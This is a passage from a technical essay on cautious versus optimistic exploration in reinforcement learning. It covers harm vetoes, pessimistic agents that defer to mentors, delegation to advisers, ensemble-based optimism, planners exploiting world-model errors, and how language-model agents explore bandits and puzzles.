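|---|---|---|---|
| best plausible case | 0.5 | 0.9 | lifts it |
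| average over hypotheses | 0.5 | 0.81 | lifts it |
| worst plausible case | 0.5 | 0 | keeps it down |

If lifting the arm really leads to Hell, only the last agent escapes. If it doesn't, that agent loses 0.4 per step for the rest of its life, because both hypotheses predict the same observations as long as the arm stays down.

The Bayes-optimal agent, which averages over its hypotheses, shows Kosoy's "Bayesian paranoia" here only if it gives Hell a probability above 4/9. Under the worst-case rule, Hell's probability makes no difference once the hypothesis counts as plausible, so the agent becomes paranoid far more easily. A cautious design therefore needs either a way to escape this paranoia or a reason to accept it.

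### A veto on any plausible harm

Yoshua Bengio proposed the cautious rule as a veto. The AI keeps track of all plausible hypotheses and doesn't take an action if any of them predicts that the action would cause a major harm, such as human deaths. If the true hypothesis is in the plausible set, its prediction of harm is enough to block an action, so any action the rule allows is safe.

Unlike the earlier proposition about harmful actions, which holds even when every hypothesis is false, this argument needs the true hypothesis to be in the plausible set. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows that the cut-off for a hypothesis's current probability has to be below δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, where δ is the accepted risk of ever excluding the true one. With a thousand hypotheses that are equally probable at the start and a risk of 5%, the cut-off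 has to be below one in 20,000, as with Sunehag and Hutter's likelihood test, so a hypothesis that the evidence has pushed down to one in 10,000 can still block an action.

The paper also proves a bound that needs no cut-off. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

probability of harm if the truth were known ≤ max over ν of [ P(ν) · P(harm under ν) ] / (δ · prior probability of the truth)

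where P(ν) is the current probability of hypothesis ν. In the same example, keeping the right-hand side below 1% means that no product in the brackets may exceed 0.0000005. A hypothesis with probability one half would then block any action whose risk it puts at more than one in a million.

A commenter objected to Bengio's rule on the grounds that doing nothing can also cause harm. Suppose an AI is flying a burning aircraft. Doing nothing kills everyone with probability 0.9, and an emergency landing does so with probability 0.2. If the rule applies to both options, it forbids both. If it exempts doing nothing, the AI is left with the more dangerous option. The rule could instead forbid only actions that are worse than doing nothing, but then a single plausible hypothesis that landing is worse would be enough to prevent it, even though the expected harm from landing is much lower.

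Another commenter replied that this is acceptable in an early system, since nobody has to put it in charge of a burning plane and it could still invent things and help design safer successors. The commenter was more worried that if the AI did nothing useful, its designers might relax the threshold until it did. This reply depends on people being able to choose where to use the AI. If AI systems already run many things, some of them will face situations in which no option is harmless.

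### Planning for the worst of the likeliest hypotheses

An agent that compares the worst cases of all its options needs no fixed default. On the burning plane it would land, provided that the landing's worst plausible case was better than that of doing nothing. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, built such an agent by taking Sunehag and Hutter's optimist and replacing the best case with the worst. (An infra-Bayesian agent also plans for the worst, but within one hypothesis rather than across several.) At each step, the agent does the following:

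1. Rank the hypotheses by their current probability and take them from the top until their total exceeds β, a number such as 0.95.
2. For every policy, find the lowest expected discounted reward that it has under any of these hypotheses.
3. Pick the policy for which this lowest figure is highest.
4. Either follow that policy or let a mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a person or a policy known to be safe.

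Steps 2 and 3 together compute max over π of min over ν of V(π, ν), where V is the expected discounted reward from the current history onward. With β = 0.8, the agent in the example considers only the harmless hypothesis and lifts its arm. With β = 0.95, it considers both hypotheses and keeps its arm down.

The agent can instead defer to the mentor. To decide whether to do so, it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, according to their current probabilities, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case figure is 0.

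Suppose β is 0.95, the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to lift the arm or keep it down, and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. With probability 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45, the agent draws a hypothesis in which the arm is harmless and the mentor lifts it. Under that hypothesis, the expected value of deferring is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the agent acting on its own. The margin is below the difference of 0.4 one time in five, so the agent has a 9% chance of deferring at each step. If the mentor lifts the arm and nothing bad happens, the agent drops the Hell hypothesis and can lift the arm itself. If the mentor keeps it down, the agent learns that this mentor doesn't lift arms and stops deferring.

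Cohen and Hutter's main theorem is about things that have never happened before. Let E be an event that an action could bring about. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be an environment that is identical to μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Write w(μ_E) for the prior probability of μ_E. Then, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E),

the agent never causes E for the first time, at any step of its life, unless the mentor chose the action. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even know that it is bad. It is enough that a program could recognise E within the computing limits that define the hypothesis class.

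The proof uses the fact that μ and μ_E predict the same observations until E happens, so evidence before then can't lower the probability of μ_E relative to that of μ. The probability of μ is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior value. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E therefore stays among the hypotheses the agent plans for. Any policy that begins by causing E then has a worst case of 0, so the agent picks a different policy or, if every policy has a worst case of 0, asks the mentor.

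The pessimist is cautious about trying actions because some environments in its class become worthless after a set trigger. This reverses the argument about asymptotically optimal agents, which had to try everything because some environments in their class become perfect after such a trigger.

The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, the theorem gives no guarantee at β = 0.99999, and a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true environment and its variants start with a higher probability. The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing an unforeseen disaster would probably also leave its mentor to find the first cure for a disease.

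In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's from the same position, and the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor picks between them with a fair coin toss. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever β is. But if the mentor never lifts its arm, the guarantee allows the agent never to lift its own. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes, and the exact agent is tractable only with very simple hypotheses.

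They also prove that, as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take. An easier method with the same aim is to train a model to imitate the mentor and penalise the agent for straying from it, but Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, find this unreliable when the imitator is Bayesian. According to the 2024 version of the paper, such an imitator has to be uncertain about its predictions in a new situation, so it gives a meaningful probability to many actions that the mentor would never take. The imitator's doubt then counts in favour of these actions, because the agent can take them with little penalty.

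### Delegating to an adviser

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, combined exploration and caution in one agent. In normal operation, it takes an action itself only if a hypothesis it has drawn recommends the action and no remaining hypothesis implies that a safe adviser would never take it. There are N hypotheses, each consisting of an MDP with finitely many states and a description of how the adviser behaves in it. All start with equal probability. The agent then works as follows:

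1. Every T steps, draw a hypothesis according to the current probabilities, as in posterior sampling.
2. At each step, find the action that is optimal under the drawn hypothesis. If the adviser might take this action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis, take it.
3. Otherwise delegate. The adviser acts, and the agent observes both the action and its result.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule and drop any hypothesis that falls below a threshold η.

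If the agent drops the drawn hypothesis before the T steps are over, then until the next draw it takes any action that passes the test in step 2, and delegates if no action passes.

The adviser must never step into a trap and must take an optimal action with probability greater than ε in every state. An action that passes the test is therefore safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. In a correction recorded in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Kosoy explains that the agent only has to be fairly confident that the adviser could take the action in that state. It doesn't need to have seen the adviser do so.

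This agent can learn that lifting the arm is safe. Suppose it gives the two hypotheses equal probability, and the adviser lifts the arm one time in ten if that is harmless and never if it leads to Hell. When the agent draws the harmless hypothesis, it would lift the arm but has to delegate. If the arm is harmless, the adviser lifts it after ten delegations on average, which refutes the Hell hypothesis. If lifting it leads to Hell, the adviser always keeps it down, and each delegation multiplies the odds of the harmless hypothesis by 0.9. With η = 0.01, the agent drops the harmless hypothesis after 44 such delegations. A harmless arm has about a 1% chance of staying down through all 44, in which case the agent never lifts it.

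For γ close enough to 1 and suitable choices of T and η, the regret under every hypothesis on the list is at most

C · ( N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ) )^(1/4)

Here A is the number of actions, τ measures how bad a repairable error can be, and C is a constant that Kosoy doesn't specify. The number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). An agent with γ = 0.99999999 looks about 10,000 times further ahead than one with γ = 0.9999, but it needs only about ten times as many delegations, and its regret bound is a tenth as large. Multiplying the number of hypotheses by ten raises the regret bound by a factor of more than 30. The agent has to know γ in advance, because T and η depend on it.

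This guarantee compares the agent with the best policy, whereas Cohen and Hutter's compares it with the adviser. The adviser can be quite bad. Where there are no traps, an adviser who acts at random is good enough, because each random action has some chance of being optimal.

### How many questions disagreement can cause

The number of hypotheses matters even more when an agent asks about every disagreement between them. The post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes a learner that imitates a demonstrator and asks for help when plausible models of the demonstrator give different probabilities. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action, for example by using the lowest probability that any plausible model gives, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If one model has the demonstrator lifting the arm 30% of the time and another has them never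 lifting it, the learner keeps the arm down 70% of the time and asks for help the other 30%.

A commenter under the post constructed a hard case with N hypotheses and N decisions. On each decision, all hypotheses but one agree. On one of the decisions, the exception is the true hypothesis and all the others recommend a catastrophic action. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time, and a million hypotheses can mean a million questions.

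Another commenter sketched a remedy, assuming that hypotheses that would deliberately mislead the learner have a total prior probability of at most m and that the true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least p. In a choice between two actions, the learner asks only if both still have support and their total probabilities differ by no more than m, since otherwise the misleading hypotheses can't have decided the outcome. While much probability remains, each answer removes about half of it. Later answers remove at least one hypothesis each. The number of questions is therefore about log(1/m) + m/p. With m = 0.001 and p = 0.000001, that is roughly a thousand questions instead of a million. But nobody knows the ratio m/p for a realistic prior, and one participant thought it could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

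### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent can also decide when to ask for help without comparing hypotheses about the world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, any algorithm with access to a mentor either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. To avoid both, the agent needs a mentor whose behaviour follows a pattern the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

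*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to MDPs with infinitely many states, where some moves can't be undone. A standard learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. The agent takes the predicted action only if it has already asked for help in a state within distance r of the current one and the mentor chose that action there. Otherwise, it asks and does what the mentor does. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

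The similarity check relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, which says that using the mentor's answer from one state in another changes the result by at most a constant times the distance between the states. The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and isn't too rich. In the version for less adversarial environments, the next state must also be reasonably unpredictable.

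Under these assumptions, both the number of questions and the regret over T steps grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The regret compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven has a very high regret. The averages per step both go to zero, but much more slowly when n is larger. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps require about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10. With n = 10, the agent would have to run for 10⁴⁴ steps to ask only 1% of the time. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting with a set of recorded data could reduce the number of questions.

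Kosoy's bound avoids this dependence on dimension by assuming finitely many states and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues write that her bound grows in proportion to the number of states, but the published formula has no explicit term for that number, and Kosoy says the number of hypotheses matters instead.

### What the designer has to supply

| Design | What it does in doubt | What it needs from outside |
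|---|---|---|
| Veto | falls back on a default | a definition of harm, reliable predictions of it, a harmless default |
| Pessimistic agent | takes the best worst case or asks | a mentor who avoids the disasters in question |
| Delegation | lets the adviser act | an adviser who avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally |
| Asking in unfamiliar states | asks | a good mentor and a measure of similarity |

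A mentor who chooses actions can be more useful than one who watches and intervenes. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if it is so complicated that the supervisor would never stumble into it. An agent that learns what the mentor does, and does only that, doesn't need the mentor to judge unfamiliar plans.

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut) summarises a 2026 result by Liaw and Plaut for an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. If it abstains, it earns 0 and doesn't learn what acting would have earned. Acting has positive value in the most familiar situation, and its value may become very negative further away, but it can't drop suddenly. Suppose acting is worth 0.5 in the most familiar situation and its value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance from there. Acting is then never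 harmful within a distance of 0.5, and at 0.6 it can lose at most 0.1. The agent explores outwards within limits of this kind, and its average regret goes to zero.

This removes paranoia where danger increases gradually, but the result depends on situations arriving independently of one another. A bad action can lose a lot of reward, but it can't change which situations come later, so this setting has no traps like Hell. The agent also needs a safe fallback and a way to tell how unfamiliar a situation is.

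One could instead try to prevent paranoia by leaving arbitrary hypotheses about Hell out of the class. Kosoy thinks some optimism of this kind is probably right. As far as she knew, people did not seriously worry that a physics experiment might destroy the world until they understood enough to name a specific danger. For example, Edward Teller suggested during the Manhattan Project that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction throughout the atmosphere.

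An agent that required a known mechanism before it took a danger seriously would lift its left arm. But this requirement removes the hypotheses that Cohen and Hutter's theorem depends on, in which everything becomes worthless after some event for no reason anyone can give. Without them, the pessimistic agent loses its guarantee against disasters that nobody foresaw, though it is still careful about dangers that its other hypotheses describe.

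## Building such agents with neural networks and language models

The agents described so far use a list of hypotheses or a table of counts. A robot whose state consists of 17 continuous numbers can use neither, because it almost never visits exactly the same state twice. Its designer instead trains neural networks to predict what each action does, and needs substitutes for the plausible set and the optimal policy.

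### Error bars instead of a plausible set

A common substitute for the plausible set is an *ensemble*, a handful of networks that learn the same predictions from different random starting points. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) informally explains that this works because the networks tend to settle on different solutions, so their predictions differ more for inputs unlike the training data.

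Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, used ensembles to build an optimistic agent called H-UCRL. Let μ(s,a) be the networks' average prediction of the next state after action a in state s, and σ(s,a) the spread of their predictions. A hypothesis f is plausible if, for every state and action and each number in the next state,

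|f(s,a) − μ(s,a)| ≤ β · σ(s,a)

where β sets the width of the error bars.

To make the five networks differ more, each one gives every recorded step a random weight, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The weight is zero with probability 1/e, or 37%, and the step then has no effect on that network's training. After one burn, there is a 90% chance that at least one network has trained without it. The chance that at least one network has trained without any of the burns falls to 23% after three and about 0.02% after ten. The ensemble thus drops a false optimistic hypothesis gradually, much as a likelihood test does.

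But networks with the same design and data can also make the same mistake. If all five have learned from a warm wall that warmth is pleasant, they may predict that touching the stove will be pleasant too, with error bars too narrow to include a burn. Every hypothesis in the plausible set then favours touching it.

The theory behind H-UCRL avoids this problem by assuming that, with high probability, the true environment lies within the error bars for all states and actions at all times. Curi and colleagues say that neural networks don't meet this condition in general, though they can be recalibrated. More recent work has looked for better uncertainty estimates. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that, in a synthetic test, another kind of network with a suitable built-in prior gave better-calibrated uncertainty than an ensemble did. *Quantile of Means*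 (2026) proves optimal regret bounds for an ensemble method that keeps no counts, in MDPs that restart after a fixed number of steps.

### Optimistic planning and costly actions

To find the most promising hypothesis, H-UCRL borrows UCRL2's trick of letting the agent choose, along with each action, where within the margins the action leads. The planner receives one extra "hallucinated" control η between −1 and 1 for each number in the state, and leaving noise aside, it predicts

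next state = μ(s,a) + β · σ(s,a) · η

An ordinary planning program can then search over a and η together. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state numbers and 6 controls, the program searches over 23 controls, but the agent carries out only the six real ones. The agent follows one policy for an episode, retrains the networks on all its data and plans again.

The regret bound contains a factor of (Lβ)^N, where N is the length of an episode and L measures how quickly the error bars change from state to state. With Lβ = 1.1 and a 400-step episode, this factor is about 4 × 10¹⁶, so the evidence for H-UCRL comes mainly from experiments.

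In one of these, a motor has to swing a pendulum from hanging down to standing upright. The agent gets a reward only near the top and a penalty for using the motor. With no penalty, H-UCRL, posterior sampling and a greedy agent that averages over its uncertainty all learned the swing. At a penalty of 0.1 the greedy agent succeeded only sometimes, and at 0.2 only H-UCRL succeeded. The greedy agent left the pendulum hanging because the penalty for moving was certain and the average predicted reward was low. It resembles the averaging agent that never walked to position 6.

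H-UCRL also learned faster than the others on the half-cheetah at every penalty, including zero. On two robot-arm tasks where the reward rose steadily towards the goal, all three did equally well, so optimism made no difference there.

The agent in these tests knows the penalty in advance and accepts it because a plausible hypothesis predicts a larger reward. This fits Kosoy's account of why such an agent would touch a stove. But the tests contain no action that looks promising and turns out to be harmful, so they provide little evidence about how quickly H-UCRL would stop taking such an action.

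### Why drawing one network failed

Posterior sampling did badly in the same tests. The agent drew one of the five networks at the start of each episode and planned with it alone. Curi and colleagues also tried larger ensembles, of up to 100 networks. At a penalty of 0.1, those with 20, 50 and 100 networks found the swing in one run out of five, and at 0.2 none did.

An experiment by Curi and colleagues helps to explain this. They saved the five networks after H-UCRL's first episode and planned with each one separately. None of the five predicted any reward, while the optimistic planner found a successful swing within the error bars. Different networks may be favourable in different parts of the swing, but none is favourable throughout. An ensemble that covered every combination of five predictions over N steps would need 5^N networks, or almost ten million for ten steps.

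So checking the five networks isn't enough to rule out a harmful action. If none of them recommends touching the stove, a sampler that plans exactly won't touch it. H-UCRL still might, because its plausible set also contains hypotheses that are favourable at every step. Osband and Van Roy had criticised UCRL2's confidence sets for allowing such hypotheses, but H-UCRL succeeded on the pendulum because it allowed them.

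### A bonus for disagreement

The extra controls become expensive when the state is large. A simulated humanoid with 67 state numbers and 21 controls would need 88. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, drop them. Their agent plans with the average prediction and maximises the sum over all steps of

reward + λ · size of σ(s,a)

so disagreement counts as extra reward. For a class of statistical models with reliable error bars, they prove that a large enough λ makes this total, with high probability, at least as high as the true expected reward of every policy. In small tests, H-UCRL took roughly three times as much computing time.

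The method also worked on a real radio-controlled car, which learned to drift into a parking space in 20 episodes despite getting a reward only close to the goal. Without the bonus, the same learning program succeeded in one of five attempts and settled on not moving in the others. When Sukhija and colleagues added a penalty for large actions to two simulated tasks, the Dreamer learning program failed at both, and a version with the bonus did much better.

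However, the argument about harmful actions no longer holds once the bonus is added. Suppose every network predicts that touching the stove gives a reward of 0, but they disagree about where the agent's hand will end up, with σ = 1. Leaving the stove alone gives a reward of 0.5, and the networks agree about what follows. An agent that looks one step ahead touches the stove whenever λ is above 0.5, although this isn't the best action under any plausible hypothesis. CROP and E2D also take such actions, but only to tell hypotheses apart, whereas here the networks may disagree about something that doesn't affect the reward. In practice an automatic tuning method sets λ, so it is hard to predict which actions the bonus will favor.

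### When the planner exploits the model's errors

Even with a single learned model, nobody can compute the optimal policy exactly. A common approximation is the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted results, samples new ones near them and repeats. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that a longer search can make the plans worse.

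Tian and colleagues used published models that predict how the features of a camera image will change. In one task, the agent had to pass through a door in a wall to reach the position shown in a goal image. The planner sampled 300 sequences of 25 actions in each of 30 rounds and kept the best 30 each time. For 148 starting problems, they ran the current plan in the simulator after every round.

| Rounds of planning | Problems the plan solved |
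|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

Meanwhile, the predicted distance from the goal kept falling. A plan can have a good predicted result because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and a longer search finds more plans that the model is wrong about. By round 30, the planner failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven failed on between 14% and 68% of such problems, and the other six on at most 8%.

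The model's own predictions hardly distinguished good plans from bad ones. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on the wall task from 39% to 52%, but lowered it on two others. Training a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalising plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones, worked better. This raised success to 76% without changing the model.

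Strictly speaking, the proposition still holds, because the agent is following its hypothesis, the model, when it chooses the bad plan. But the designer's test becomes unreliable, because a short search may find no plan that starts with the harmful action, while a longer search finds one that looks good only because of a modelling error. An optimistic agent is probably more exposed to this problem, because its planner also searches for favourable outcomes within the model's error bars.

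*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes retraining the world model on what happens when the planner's actions are carried out. An agent that learns as it acts already does this. When a plan fails, the agent corrects the model that produced it, but the correction comes too late if the plan has led into a trap.

### Planning six steps ahead

A planner can also fail by not looking far enough ahead. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) tested this with an agent called the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. Most of the time, Inq takes the action with the best average result over its hypotheses. It also explores, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. Inq meets the strong optimality requirement discussed earlier, so the theorem about destruction or incapacitation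 applies to it. The proposition about harmful actions does not apply, because Inq takes some actions purely for information.

Cohen and colleagues compared Inq with posterior sampling and with BayesExp, another agent that explores to gain information. Each agent had to find a dispenser in a grid, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent entered its cell. All of the agents planned only six steps ahead, and results were averaged over 50 runs. In a 10 × 10 grid, the three performed about equally. In a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did similarly well and posterior sampling did worse.

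This is probably because the sampling agent often drew a hypothesis that placed the dispenser more than six steps away. The planner then found no reward within six steps, so the agent moved at random. If the agent moves one cell at a time in four directions, it can reach at most 85 of the larger grid's 400 cells in six steps. Optimal planning would have sent it straight to where that hypothesis placed the dispenser.

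These random moves could also make the argument fail. The experiment's description mentions no harmful cells, but an agent moving at random could walk into one that the drawn hypothesis marked as harmful, if the cell stayed beyond its six-step view until it was too late to turn back.

### Language models that carry out posterior sampling

Language models make it possible to write hypotheses as text. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, split posterior sampling among three of them:

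1. One keeps a written summary of what the agent knows about the environment and how uncertain it is.
2. Another reads the summary and writes down one plausible hypothesis.
3. A third acts for an episode as would be best if that hypothesis were true.
4. The first then updates the summary with what happened.

Arumugam and Griffiths tried this on a bandit with five levers, one giving a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. All three language models were GPT-4o. The result depended heavily on the second model's *temperature*, a setting for how random its output is. At temperatures up to 1, the hypothesis it wrote often just favoured the lever with the most successes so far, so the agent explored too little. They expected the agent's regret to grow in proportion to time in a longer test. At 1.2, the agent had less regret over 100 steps than ordinary posterior sampling.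 The third model had little difficulty choosing the best lever under each hypothesis, so the weak point in this test was how the second model sampled hypotheses.

In RiverSwim, an agent can take a reward of 0.005 at its starting point or swim against the current for a reward of 1, and each stroke upstream succeeds only 35% of the time. GPT-4o struggled to keep the summary accurate even when the river had only three positions. With o1-mini, the agent matched ordinary posterior sampling, but its planning failed again on a longer river. Reflexion, a design in which a language model writes advice to itself after each attempt, stopped swimming upstream and took the small reward.

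The method did best on puzzles with clear feedback. It found three-digit lock codes and five-letter words in fewer attempts than the other language-model agents, although it had no instructions to explore.

In a customer-service task, GPT-4o listed possible causes of a customer's problem and sometimes left out the real one. Posterior sampling has no step that would add a missing cause. The agent still solved many problems, and the other designs did not do significantly better. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the true cause, without marking it as the answer, their agent did far better than the others.

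### Language models that choose for themselves

A simpler approach is to show a language model the results so far and ask what to do next. The model usually explores too little, though the instructions matter. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that explicit prompting made exploration in bandits significantly more efficient. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tested how much help a model needs by having it repeatedly choose which of two other agents to give a task to, and measuring how often it locked in on one of them.

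| Who chooses | Lock-in | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| language model alone | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| language model given the UCB formula | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| language model given computed UCB scores | 0.0% | 9.9 |
| UCB1 | 0.0% | 9.8 |

Knowing the formula was therefore not enough. The model could act on the scores, but it couldn't reliably compute them.

A sample answer in *When Greedy Wins* (2025) shows how too small a constant in the UCB formula can keep an agent on the lever that already looks best, even when the arithmetic is right. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on bandits had to choose among five levers after 21 pulls. Lever 1 had averaged 1.723 over ten pulls, and lever 4 had averaged 0.995 over two. The model named the UCB formula, set its constant to 1 "for simplicity" and chose lever 1. With that constant, lever 1 scores 2.27 and lever 4 scores 2.23. With UCB1's constant of √2, lever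 4 scores higher, at 2.74 to 2.50.

A model can also choose well without following any such rule. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) had Gemma 4 31B search for good materials and worked out what UCB margin would explain each choice. The margins jumped around, more like those of random selection than those of a standard search algorithm, although the model found better materials than random selection did. No fixed or smoothly changing UCB rule matched its choices. Good results therefore don't show that such an agent avoids harmful actions for the reason Kosoy gave.

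### Returns to a known harmful action

These experiments report rewards, regret, success rates or lock-in, but none counted how often an agent went back to an action it had already found harmful. In the five-lever bandit, every wrong pull adds 0.2 to regret on average, so a regret of 10 after 100 steps means about 50 wrong pulls. It doesn't show how many of those were first tries and how many came after the agent had good evidence against the lever.

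An agent that explores too little won't reliably avoid a hot stove either. It will seldom return to a stove that burned it on the first touch, but after a few lucky touches it may keep touching the stove and never learn that leaving it alone is better.

A direct test on language models would also have to give the actions neutral names. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that semantic priors, the expectations that come with words, bias how these models explore. A model might avoid an action called "touch the hot stove" because of its name, regardless of past rewards. Arumugam and Griffiths's design would suit such a test well because it includes a written hypothesis for each episode. Each time the agent returned to the bad action, one could check whether the action followed from the hypothesis or the model acting on the hypothesis made a mistake.
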